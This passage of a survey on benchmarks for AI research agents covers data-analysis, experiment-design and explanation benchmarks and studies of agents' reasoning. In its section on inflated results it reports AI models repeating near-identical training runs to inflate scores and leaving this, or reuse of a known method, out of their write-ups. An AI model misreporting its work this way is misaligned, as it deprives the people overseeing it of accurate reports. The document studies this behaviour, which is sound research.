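| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 19.6% | 27.5% | 78.4% | 73.5% |
| o1-preview, self-debug | 42.2% | 41.2% | 92.2% | 91.2% |

The experts' advice helped GPT-4o solve eight more tasks and Claude only two more, while o1-preview solved one fewer. All three models produced fewer programs that ran successfully. Chen and colleagues explain that the experts often recommended specialised tools that the models could not use properly. The advice led agents to attempt the right analysis, but the resulting programs were more likely to crash than those written without it, which might run perfectly and still produce an empty figure.

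These results favour the agents more than they appear to. Each agent tried every task three times, and the researchers counted only the best attempt according to the benchmark's own grades. This partly resembles oracle feedback, because someone who knows the answer chooses which attempt to keep, although the agent does not learn its score.

Chen and colleagues thought people should test agents on individual tasks like these before claiming that agents could automate research from start to finish, as they said the first version of The AI Scientist had done. They expected agents to begin as "science co-pilots" for people who could write the code themselves but wanted to save time. A trained person took two and a half to three hours on average to adapt existing code for one task, while an agent could usually write a meaningful draft within ten minutes.

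### DiscoveryBench scores since 2024

Ai2 later included DiscoveryBench in a larger collection of tests, *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), as the only test in the data-analysis category. The team tested 57 agents on tasks that ranged from finding papers to carrying out whole projects. The best agent on DiscoveryBench, OpenAI's o3 model in a ReAct scaffold, scored 33.7 and cost about 4 cents per question.

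That is about twice the 16.3 that the best agent without oracle feedback scored in 2024. Comparing it with the headline figure of 25% would understate the improvement.

The lead over other agents was small. The 33.7 had a 95% margin of error of 5.1 points. Asta v0, a system Ai2 designed for scientific research, scored 33.2 at six times the cost, and GPT-5 in a ReAct scaffold scored 30.5.

Three papers from 2026 report slightly higher scores:

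- Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse (2026), in *Agentics 2.0*, cited 33.7 as the best score on AstaBench's leaderboard in March and reported 37.3 for their own system. It combines evidence from a ReAct agent with evidence that a language model extracts by reading the tables directly.
- *SciDER* (2026), also from March, describes a research system that scored 35.4 using Claude Sonnet 4.
- Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to analyse scientific data. In July they reported that the training had raised its score from 20.0 to 35.2.

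None of these is clearly better than 33.7, given the margin of error. Gliozzo and colleagues also used only 186 of the tasks. They left out one dataset and two other questions, which could have moved the average in either direction.

Xu and colleagues' result is still impressive, because a model with 14 billion parameters matched much larger ones. Training rewarded the model for each step of an analysis that a hidden checker could verify, before it reached a final answer. On DABStep, a set of business data problems, the model improved much less, from 12.4% to 17.8%, so what it learned seems fairly specific to scientific hypotheses.

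The models used in these papers are now well behind the best ones. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the strongest late-2026 models. It turned 40 DiscoveryBench tasks into conversations in which a language model plays a researcher who holds some of the background information, approves the agent's plan and reviews its result. It also includes 160 tasks from four other benchmarks. When the simulated researcher had no particular personality, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 51.0 across all five benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra 44.9 and the older GPT-5 mini 26.4.

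These averages suggest that newer models are better at this kind of work, but they cannot be read as DiscoveryBench scores. The comparison between models is also less clear because Wu and colleagues used the same model for the agent and the simulated researcher, so a weaker agent also worked with a weaker simulated researcher.

None of the studies by Gliozzo, Xu, Wu and their colleagues includes ScienceAgentBench. The benchmark's 2024 results are a poor guide to current agents because the best model tested, o1-preview, came out before even o3.

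### Different judges

Comparing DiscoveryBench scores from different papers is risky because they used different judge models. Majumder and colleagues used GPT-4, Gliozzo and colleagues GPT-4o, Xu and colleagues GPT-5 Mini, and Wu and colleagues GPT-6 Astra.

A test on laboratory protocols shows how much the choice of judge can affect scores. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a second judge, Claude Opus 5, regraded nine models' answers to 20 tasks using the same instructions. Every model's score rose, by 2.5 to 10.6 points and by 5.7 on average. The average rise is larger than the difference between the 33.7 in AstaBench and the 37.3 that Gliozzo and colleagues reported. Claude Opus 5 gained the most when it graded its own answers, although the first judge had also ranked it highest.

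The ranking hardly changed, however. Two pairs of models with similar scores swapped places, and the rest stayed in order. Scores are therefore hard to compare across papers that use different judges, but differences within one paper are more reliable. Pass-or-fail results are less stable than rankings, because a small shift in score can move a model across the pass mark. *K-Bench* (2026), which used three judges to assess nine models on requests from real scientists, found that the number of models that passed depended on which judges were on the panel.

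Changing the judge sometimes has little effect on scores. GPT-4o in a ReAct scaffold scored 15.4 in the original DiscoveryBench paper and 13.2 in AstaBench, a difference well within the margin of error.

A single table may mix scores from different judges. Xu and colleagues list scores of 13.2 for GPT-4o, 23.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 26.9 for GPT-5 Mini, exactly what the three models got in AstaBench's ReAct scaffold. Separate runs with a different judge would be very unlikely to produce the same scores, so Xu and colleagues probably took them from AstaBench. If they did, some of their model's lead over those three could come from the difference in judges. Their comparison with the untrained Qwen3-14B, which does not appear in AstaBench's results, is more trustworthy.

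### Why the scores have stayed in the thirties

One could conclude from the scores since 2025 that AI systems have hardly improved at data-driven discovery. AstaBench's other results make this doubtful.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both scored 30.5 on DiscoveryBench in a ReAct scaffold. On SUPER-Expert, which tests whether agents can set up and run machine-learning experiments from other researchers' code, GPT-4.1 scored 11.2 and GPT-5 scored 41.1. Since GPT-5 was much better on SUPER-Expert but no better on DiscoveryBench, something other than skill at running analyses probably limits the DiscoveryBench scores.

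The scoring is one possible cause. An agent can analyse the data correctly and still lose half its points by describing the relationship more broadly than the reference answer does. Gliozzo and colleagues found that agents did fairly well at identifying contexts and variables but had trouble with relationships. That fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the agents got the relationships wrong. Scores from human experts would help decide between the two explanations, but Majumder and colleagues compared only AI agents. If experts also scored about 35, the benchmark would have little room left to measure progress.

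Agents do much better on some other tests that supply the data. According to Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 81.1% of a set of biology data problems correctly in November, and GPT-6 Astra answered 79.3%. These results suggest that a score in the thirties on DiscoveryBench is not the limit of what current agents can do with a dataset. But the models are newer and the problems are different, so the results don't show what these models would score on DiscoveryBench.

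DiscoveryBench tasks also vary a lot in difficulty. Some of its World Bank tasks use six files with only two rows and two columns each. Gliozzo and colleagues found that a language model could do well on several of the smaller datasets by reading the tables, without writing analysis code. The same method solved none of the tasks in three sets from a long-running American survey, where the tables have about 8,800 to 12,700 rows.

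Scores also vary with the kind of question, and all the agents that Gliozzo and colleagues tested did worst when they had to find the variables. With one model, the system that only read the tables scored 27.9 when it had to find the context and 6.6 when it had to find the variables. Majumder and colleagues also found in 2024 that hidden variables were harder to find than hidden relationships. Working out which quantities matter is closer to what a scientist does when starting a project, so a single average hides the result most relevant to autonomy.

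### Which stages the agent carries out

The table compares the two benchmarks using the stages of research set out earlier.

| Stage | DiscoveryBench | ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The builders choose it, and it contains part of the answer | The builders choose it |
| Obtaining data | The builders supply the data and describe the columns | The builders supply the data and describe the files |
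| Forming a hypothesis | The agent fills in the missing part | Most tasks do not ask for one |
| Designing a test | The agent chooses the method | The agent chooses the method, sometimes with expert advice |
| Running the test | The agent writes and runs code | The agent writes a program |
| Interpreting the outcome | The agent states a conclusion | The agent mostly produces predictions, numbers or figures |
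| Checking the result | A language model compares it with the reference answer | A program or a language model checks the output |
| Reporting | The agent writes a short statement | The agent saves its code and output |

Both benchmarks mainly test the middle of a study. Neither requires an agent to decide that a question is worth asking, and an agent can get full marks without checking its own result. ScienceAgentBench is narrower, since a program can meet the standard without anyone drawing a scientific conclusion from it. DiscoveryBench requires a conclusion, but one that people have already reached. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their training method, which can verify that a step in an analysis is valid but not that the agent has made a new discovery.

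Some newer tests give the agent more of the work. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) removes the question, so an agent has to explore a dataset and propose several hypotheses of its own. The test checks these against 60,000 samples that show what happens after an intervention, allowing a 10% error in effect size, instead of comparing their wording with a published answer. This avoids much of the trouble with judges, but it works only when the builders can generate such samples, which they usually cannot do for a real society or ecosystem.

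*DISCERN* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if data are trustworthy, a stage that DiscoveryBench's builders had largely completed before the agent started. Agents got perfect scores in 60.8% of the tests of data quality and 34.2% of the tests that required them to verify an analysis. They got perfect scores in only 0.6% of the hardest tests, which required them to propose hypotheses and revise them in response to criticism. A perfect score is a demanding standard, and answers that missed it may still have been useful. But the mistakes included rejecting sound data and noticing a limitation without mentioning it in the conclusion. An agent could make either mistake in real research and still do well on a benchmark that supplies reliable data and grades only the final answer.

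## Benchmarks that require experiments and explanations

DiscoveryBench has agents analyse data that somebody else collected, so they never have to decide what to measure next. In three benchmarks from late 2026, the agent makes that decision. It has a limited budget to run experiments in a simulated system or request measurements that a real laboratory has already made. Other recent work lets the agent decide what is worth finding.

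### Working out the form of a law

BACON's builders chose its variables and the kinds of formula it would favour. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests how well agents do with much less help. It does not give them an ansatz, the physicists' term for the assumed form of a law.

Unsatz contains 80 invented systems, or "worlds", from 20 domains such as ecology, mechanics and chemical kinetics. A program generates each world from a private random seed, so no model can have read the answer during training. The agent buys experiments and proposes equations, and a fitting program, the same one for every agent, finds the best coefficients for those equations.

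In one ecology world, the agent can measure two populations and control the supply of a nutrient. It has a budget of 243 units. It can change the starting populations, add a pulse to one of them, hold one fixed, or use units to extend the run. It can also use units on an assay, which reveals the exact value of one hidden quantity at one moment. An assay for a hidden quantity that does not exist returns nothing, so the agent can learn how many hidden quantities there are.

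This world has two hidden stores of food. Each population grows on one store and depletes the other, so the populations compete only through the stores. GPT-6 Astra used assays to establish that there were two hidden quantities, compared one-store and two-store models as it collected more data, and submitted a model that passed.

Passing depends only on prediction. The benchmark tests the final model on experiments the agent never saw, including conditions outside the normal range, new interventions and much longer runs. For worlds without randomness, the error on the hardest group of tests must be less than a tenth of the system's own variation. GPT-6 Astra's ecology model had an error of 0.091, just inside the limit, so the world counts as solved even though the model was wrong about which population depletes which store. An ecologist would probably consider that a serious mistake.

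GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 worlds without randomness, nine older methods for finding equations together solved 14, while GPT-6 Astra solved 39 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31.

Most failures came from wrong equations rather than poor experiments. Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations, with unknown coefficients, to the data from each of the agents' 490 failed attempts. In 268 cases the result passed the hidden tests, so the agent had collected enough data to succeed. They also swapped data between agents in worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved. GPT-6 Astra's equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's data, but the failing agents' equations passed in only 11 of 197 cases when fitted to GPT-6 Astra's data.

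Finding which quantities affect one another was not enough either. In a network of twelve nodes, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both identified all sixteen connections. GPT-6 Astra modeled the relationships between nodes as curves and passed. DeepSeek modeled them as straight lines, and its error was about ten times as large.

Agents also put too much weight on a good fit to their own data. In an ecology world, DeepSeek revised its model and cut the error on the data it had collected by 76%. But the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126, because the new equations let one population grow without limit.

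The benchmark removes some of the difficulty of real research. The builders kept a world only if its true equations passed the tests when fitted to experiments within the agent's budget, and the agent can always write those equations in the provided language. A scientist has no guarantee that the answer can be found with the means available. Ji and colleagues also compared the agents only with other software, so nobody knows how many worlds a good physicist would solve.

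### Spending a laboratory's budget

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) uses real measurements instead of invented worlds. It has six campaigns, two each in biology, chemistry and materials science. The agent orders experiments in batches and uses each set of results to choose the next. In five campaigns, a program stands in for the laboratory and returns results from published studies. In the sixth, a model built from such results predicts each experiment's result.

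In one campaign, the agent searches 604 magnetic alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel, judged by their coercivity, the strength of the opposing magnetic field needed to demagnetise them. It can measure 64 alloys, in four rounds of 16. The promising alloys form two separate groups. Earlier research points to one group, near an even mix of cobalt and nickel, and an agent that measured only the alloys closest to that mix would find 39 of the best 60.

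Wen and Liu therefore made half of the discovery score depend on whichever group the agent covers worse. An agent that finds only the well-known group scores at most 0.25, below the 0.60 needed to pass, so it cannot succeed on knowledge of the literature alone.

The agent must also deliver a program that ranks 307 other alloys that it could not measure. The ranking score gives most weight to the top places. A good alloy counts in full in first place, by half in third place, and by one-third in seventh place. The benchmark divides the total for the top 20 by the total for a perfect ranking, and the agent needs at least 0.65. Only 5 of 30 attempts at this campaign passed both tests, and in 9 attempts the agent never reached the second group of alloys.

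Across the six campaigns, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 13 of its 18 trials (72%) and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 of 18 (67%). The ten models together succeeded in 51 of 180 (28%).

Systems that did well at ranking did not always do well at discovery. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the ranking test in 11 of its 18 trials but the discovery test in only 5. In one trial of a campaign on nucleases, enzymes that cut DNA or RNA, it found 195 successful variants, more than the 190 required. However, many were near-copies of one another, and they covered 142 families when the benchmark required 175. GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite weakness, passing the discovery test 11 times but the ranking test only 6 times. Which weakness matters more depends on whether a laboratory wants a better enzyme now or a guide to what to try next.

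People still set the objective, listed every candidate and decided in advance what would count as success. The pass marks are based on Wen and Liu's reference solution, so 72% is not a comparison with human scientists. They estimate that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours for a campaign, but report no expert's attempt. The benchmark also supplies recorded results immediately and already interpreted, so it leaves out the slow and ambiguous measurements that Bisht and colleagues consider the main obstacle to autonomy.

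### Explaining as well as predicting

An agent can pass both of these benchmarks without explaining why its model works. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether an agent's findings help people understand something. They worked with ten scientists on 26 problems in six fields, including ten in neuroscience and seven in astrophysics. Each problem starts from an observation that researchers have only partly explained. The agent runs experiments, usually with a scientific simulator, then submits a written explanation, a program that makes predictions from that explanation, and a laboratory notebook.

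One problem concerns ARC, a planned fusion reactor that would use magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a doughnut shape. Physicists have different models of how turbulence carries heat and particles through the plasma. Two of these models agree on how well the plasma keeps its energy, but one predicts twice as much fusion power as the other. The agent has to find out why. The answer involves how turbulence changes the distribution of temperature and density inside the plasma, and a good explanation should also help predict what would happen in a larger reactor or a stronger magnetic field.

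Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether an explanation contradicts basic assumptions of the field. The benchmark measures predictive accuracy by running the agent's program on new data. The judges then answer insight questions about what else the explanation can account for. The 26 problems have 306 such questions in total. The judges may check an answer with the simulator, but an answer counts only if it follows from the agent's explanation rather than from what the judge already knew.

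A problem's overall score is the total for predictions and insights divided by the maximum possible total. If the explanation violates any basic assumption, the score is zero.

| | Overall score | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems with a violated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
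| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6% | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Human reference | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's predictions were almost as accurate as the human reference, but its explanations contained answers to fewer than half as many insight questions. Claude Fable 5.1 was equally accurate and did much better on insight. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, the more accurate agent had the lower insight score about 40% of the time.

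The agents and the scientists they are compared with worked under different conditions. Each agent had four hours and one graphics processor per problem, and Geng and colleagues blocked the agents from reading the original research. The human reference is the progress that scientists have made on the problem so far, with no time limit. A scientist who had never seen the problem and had four hours might do much worse than 69.7%, but nobody has tested this.

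The human research also supplied some of the insight questions. Others came from questions the original studies had left open and from the experts' suggestions, which is presumably why the human reference falls short of 100%. Still, people had an advantage on questions drawn from their own findings. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get no credit for an equally valuable discovery that the questions did not cover.

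In one experiment that helps to explain the gap, they showed Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions before it started on two of the problems. The insight part of its overall score rose by 32.5 points on a problem about a worm's nervous system and by 15.8 points on the fusion problem. Some of the gap therefore exists because agents did not know which further questions to pursue. But scientists do not receive such a list either, and working out what else an explanation should explain is part of research.

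In other ways, the scores may overstate the agents' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7% when the judges counted only insights it had stated itself and deliberately tested. About half of its score therefore came from conclusions the judges had to infer. The experts who reviewed some of the submissions also thought the automated judges were sometimes too generous.

A fusion expert rated Claude Fable 5.1's work on ARC above the other submissions they had reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. The agent noticed that one result might be an artefact of a simulator setting, but never changed the setting to find out. The work is still impressive for four hours, and a physicist could easily suggest the missing test. The omission would be more serious in a system working alone, because nobody would be there to suggest the test.

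Some low scores may reflect problems with the tasks more than the agents' abilities. In its notes on how worms navigate, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the task did not define the two signals it had to predict and that it had no example recordings. It asked for clarification, then submitted a report in which it said it had not established a mechanism. Claude Fable 5.1 chose some neurons to stand for the missing signals and based an explanation on them. Geng and colleagues treat both submissions as failures. But if GPT-6 Astra described the task accurately, its response was sensible, and a human colleague would have answered its request for clarification.

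### AutoDiscovery and Bayesian surprise

People chose the problem in all three benchmarks, but *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset with no question and chooses which hypotheses to test. It decides which results to follow up by how surprising they are, measured by how much each result changes a language model's beliefs.

Suppose the system queries the model ten times about the hypothesis that pupils in smaller classes get higher marks, and eight of the answers are "true". The system represents belief in the hypothesis as a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each probability between 0 and 1 is. It starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally plausible, then adds the eight "true" answers to the first number and the two "false" answers to the second. This gives Beta(9, 3), whose average is 9/12,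 or 0.75.

The system then writes and runs an analysis, shows the model the results and asks ten more times. If the model now answers "true" only once, the belief becomes Beta(10, 12), with an average of 0.45. The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two curves:

surprise = ∫ after(θ) × ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

Here θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The surprise in this example is about 2.4, and it would be 0 if the curve had not changed.

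A result counts as surprising only if the average belief crosses 0.5, as it did here. If the model had answered "true" all ten times after seeing the results, the average would have risen to 0.86 and the result would have earned no credit. Strong confirmation of a claim the model already rated as probably true therefore earns no more credit in the search than a failed analysis.

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses as a tree, with each new one building on the results along its branch. It returns more often to branches that have produced surprises but also tries those it has explored less. Agarwal and colleagues ran it on 21 datasets using GPT-4o, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. They showed a sample of these results to people with advanced degrees in science or engineering, who also found 67% of them surprising.

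People also rated the results fairly highly for interest (0.73 on average) and usefulness (0.79), but searching for surprise gave no advantage on either measure. Searching for results that the model called interesting gave averages of 0.74 and 0.78, and searching for ones it called useful gave 0.73 and 0.78. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are probably too subjective to guide a search. Their data also fit the less favourable conclusion that surprise is no better a guide to what matters than asking the model directly.

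Another difficulty is that surprise is measured against the model's own beliefs. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) examined AutoDiscovery's results on a hurricane dataset and found that in most cases the evidence had made the model less confident in its hypothesis. A model can therefore be surprised often because it guesses wrong, without changing how anyone understands hurricanes. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns of a related problem, that searches that reward informative experiments can end up in edge cases that are "statistically informative but theoretically dull".

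AutoDiscovery also measures surprise without taking its earlier discoveries into account. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked experts to review results that the system had counted as surprising, and they judged that about 30% of those in neuroscience and 25% in social science could be derived from its earlier discoveries. The paper proposes comparing each result with beliefs that include those discoveries.

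Students at the University of Washington had mixed results when they used AutoDiscovery on their own projects, according to Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*. For one group, it suggested an intriguing possibility, that routine tests of lithium batteries may make them age faster. This rested on a correlation, so it would need a controlled experiment. Another group was designing proteins that switch on under light. AutoDiscovery found a feature shared by the designs that worked, and the pattern held for every design the group had tested in the laboratory. The pattern also matched a long-established principle of protein binding, so it was useful to the students but probably not very surprising to biologists.

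### Scoring claims that nobody asked for

*Searching for What Matters* tests an agent's hypotheses by simulated intervention. It uses 15 artificial datasets, each with more than 50 variables and at least a million rows. The researchers planted 351 causal relationships across them. One might be that customers who have not bought anything for more than 47 days are six percentage points more likely to leave. The agent is told only which outcome to explain. It gets full credit for a relationship if it identifies the variable, the threshold, the direction and the approximate size of the effect.

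AutoDiscovery did not do well, with an F1 score of 0.27. Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 0.35, and HypAgent, which the researchers built themselves, scored 0.49. All three used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After HypAgent accepts a hypothesis, it subtracts the variation that the hypothesis explains, so its next search concentrates on what is left.

The researchers suggest that AutoDiscovery prioritized unexpected correlations over real but unsurprising causes. The benchmark may have made this worse because another Claude model had proposed the relationships to plant, so many of them probably seemed plausible to Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the start. HypAgent's lead also warrants some caution, since the same team designed the agent and the test.

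HypAgent missed 172 of the planted relationships. In 119 of these, it had found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong. This is much the same weakness as in Unsatz, where agents often identified which variables affected which but could not write the right equation.

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real data and scores the quality of their evidence. Its 40 tasks come from published studies in ten fields. The agent receives the data and a neutral research goal but none of the study's conclusions. A language model then scores each of the agent's claims on 29 criteria, such as whether the data support it, whether the agent tested other explanations and whether the result holds in other data. An agent can score well by reaching a conclusion that the original study did not, or by showing that an apparent effect is not real.

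In one chemistry task, the data show the tiny delay between light hitting a molecule and an electron escaping. The curves contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but could come from the method used to draw a smooth curve through the data points. An agent can find out only by trying other methods. The four agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 out of 100 on this task.

Their averages over all 40 tasks ranged from 58.4 to 60.3. They earned about 80% of the points for leaving a clear trail from data to claim, and slightly more for novelty. But they earned only 11% to 16% of the points for testing alternative explanations, and 9% to 14% for showing that a result survived changes in the data or method. The high marks for novelty fit RAND's point that it is easy to produce a statement nobody has written down before.

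Yang and colleagues' conclusion that genuine scientific discovery "remains out of reach" is far too strong for their evidence. All four agents used the same modest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode switched off, and each tried every task once. With full reasoning, that model's overall score on EurekaBench was about half of Claude Fable 5.1's. No one has checked the judge's marks against those of human experts, either. The results are better evidence about what a modest model leaves undone than about what the best agents can do.

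### Why the results differ so much

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of its trials on Autonomous Science Bench and in 60% of the worlds in Unsatz, but scored only 28.7% overall on EurekaBench. The tests define and judge success very differently, as the table shows. OpenHypBench is the benchmark from *Searching for What Matters*.

| Test | What earns credit | Source of the data | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
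| Unsatz | Accurate predictions in new conditions | Invented systems | A program |
| Autonomous Science Bench | Good designs and a good ranking of others | Mostly recorded laboratory results | A program |
| EurekaBench | Accurate predictions and answers to insight questions | Mostly simulators of real systems | A program for predictions, two language models for the rest |
| OpenHypBench | Correct causal claims | Invented relationships in realistic datasets | Simulated interventions, and a language model for matching |
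| TruthInsightBench | Well-supported claims | Data from published studies | A language model |

Most of the difference probably comes from how each benchmark defines success. The tasks in Unsatz and Autonomous Science Bench have known solutions that pass. EurekaBench uses problems that people have only partly solved, and even the human reference scores 63.7%. If EurekaBench had measured only predictions, GPT-6 Astra would have looked nearly equal to scientists. If Unsatz had required a correct explanation, the ecology model that was wrong about the food stores would have failed. The tests therefore agree more than their headline scores suggest. The best agents are good at finding predictive models but much less reliable at explaining why they work.

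An agent that experiments on a simulator can explain only what the simulator does. One EurekaBench problem is about how a worm's neurons switch between states for moving forwards and backwards. GPT-6 Astra reported that in its experiments the two groups of neurons mostly became active together, and Claude Fable 5.1 never saw them alternate either. Both agents may have missed the settings that produce the switching. But if the simulator does not reproduce it, an agent has no switching to explain and loses marks if it honestly reports that.

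Simulated data also caused problems for AutoDiscovery in one of the student projects. It found nothing worth pursuing in 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor, but found about 15 possible leads in real reactor measurements. The students thought this was because the model's expectations came from the real world and did not fit the simulated data. Recorded measurements avoid this problem, but limit an agent to experiments that somebody has already done.

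The choice of judge is closely tied to how much freedom the agent has. A program can grade a prediction or a ranking, and rerunning it gives the same result. It is much harder to write a program that can grade answers to questions nobody has asked yet, so the more open tests rely at least partly on language models. AutoDiscovery relies on a language model even more heavily, because the same model proposes the hypotheses and determines which results count as surprising.

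## How well AI systems judge their own research

In EurekaBench, Claude Fable 5.1 left out a test that would have shown whether one of its fusion results was an artefact. A physicist who asked for that test would have been doing part of the science. An agent can work without that physicist only if it chooses useful experiments, revises its conclusions when results contradict them, and reports its findings accurately. Recent studies suggest that the best agents now choose experiments well, at least when a computer can score the outcome quickly, but are still unreliable at interpreting their results.

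### Evidence that agents collect and do not use

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains, from molecular simulation to working out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. In one domain, the agent has to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution, and it can add reagents, measure acidity or do a flame test. The sample is limited, so the agent has to pick tests that distinguish between the remaining candidates.

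The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces, which are records of what an agent wrote and did during a run. The labels included stating a hypothesis, testing it and updating a belief. On 25 traces, the model's labels agreed with people's 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another.

| What happened in the trace | Share of traces |
|---|---|
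| The agent collected evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so agents did not necessarily ignore contrary evidence in the other 74%. Only 29% of traces contain any change of belief, so contrary evidence seems to have caused most of the changes.

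Leaving evidence unused is also not always a mistake. Agents did this most often (in 82% of traces) in domains where they mainly had to carry out a known procedure, and they did best in those domains. The 60% rate in domains that require forming and testing hypotheses is more worrying. Even the best agent scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion task and of a task about molecular structure. In those two domains, the chance that an agent would succeed every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

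Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds will not fix this. They gave each model a separate set of questions to measure its knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how well different factors explained which runs succeeded. The base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

The scaffold's share is probably so low partly because the study compared only two scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model calls its tools. Neither included a second agent to look for neglected evidence. The researchers also tried a much stronger kind of help, starting an agent partway through a successful run. In the harder chemistry domains, this improved results only when the agent received nearly the whole run.

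The study tested three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, all now well behind the best ones. It had no human comparison, so nobody knows how often a chemist's notes would show the same faults. One of its senior researchers, Krishnan, also helped write the argument that agents are not built for autonomous discovery, so the study is not independent support for that argument.

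*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, by withdrawing or reversing the evidence behind the expected answer. An agent that relies on the evidence should then change its answer. When the researchers withdrew the evidence, agents said in only 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the expected answer anyway. In about 6% of all runs, therefore, they noticed the problem and did not give the expected answer. When the researchers reversed the evidence, agents changed their answer to match it in 61% of runs and kept their original answer in 30%.

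These figures show that the problem persists, but they measure something different from the earlier study's, so they cannot show whether newer models have improved. Some of the agents' reluctance to change their answers may be reasonable, since a scientist would also hesitate to abandon a well-established result because of one dataset. But a scientist should then say that the answer comes from earlier knowledge, because readers will otherwise take it as a finding from the new data.

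### Inflated results

Reporting was also a problem when the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training language models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

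GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, which left 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method is useless. For example, if the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model from different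 points in training. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

The write-ups also described each method's workings in detail without making clear that those workings had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the methods. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In each case, a person has to check everything the agent reports before using the results.

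Newer models did better on the task but had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO but did not mention this in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Even a model that already knew the answer could not match the original, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

The test is weaker evidence of how well agents invent methods than of how they report results. It used a single problem, and Epoch AI chose a human method, SDPO, that had already succeeded. Many capable researchers with the same computing budget would also have failed to find something as good. People also report the best of several identical runs, but we don't know how many of these researchers would have done so.

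### Two questions that researchers had already answered

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. Agents reported their failures fairly honestly but could not recover from them. The researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and asked people who had worked on those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a certain kind of model expects. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and a $3,000 model usage budget for each question, plus computing for experiments.

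The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were sensible and close to the ones the human teams had started with. But they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

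Both agents gave up on promising ideas too soon. On the question about personalities, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, the agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining 110 hours. Each agent finished with more than half of its money unspent.

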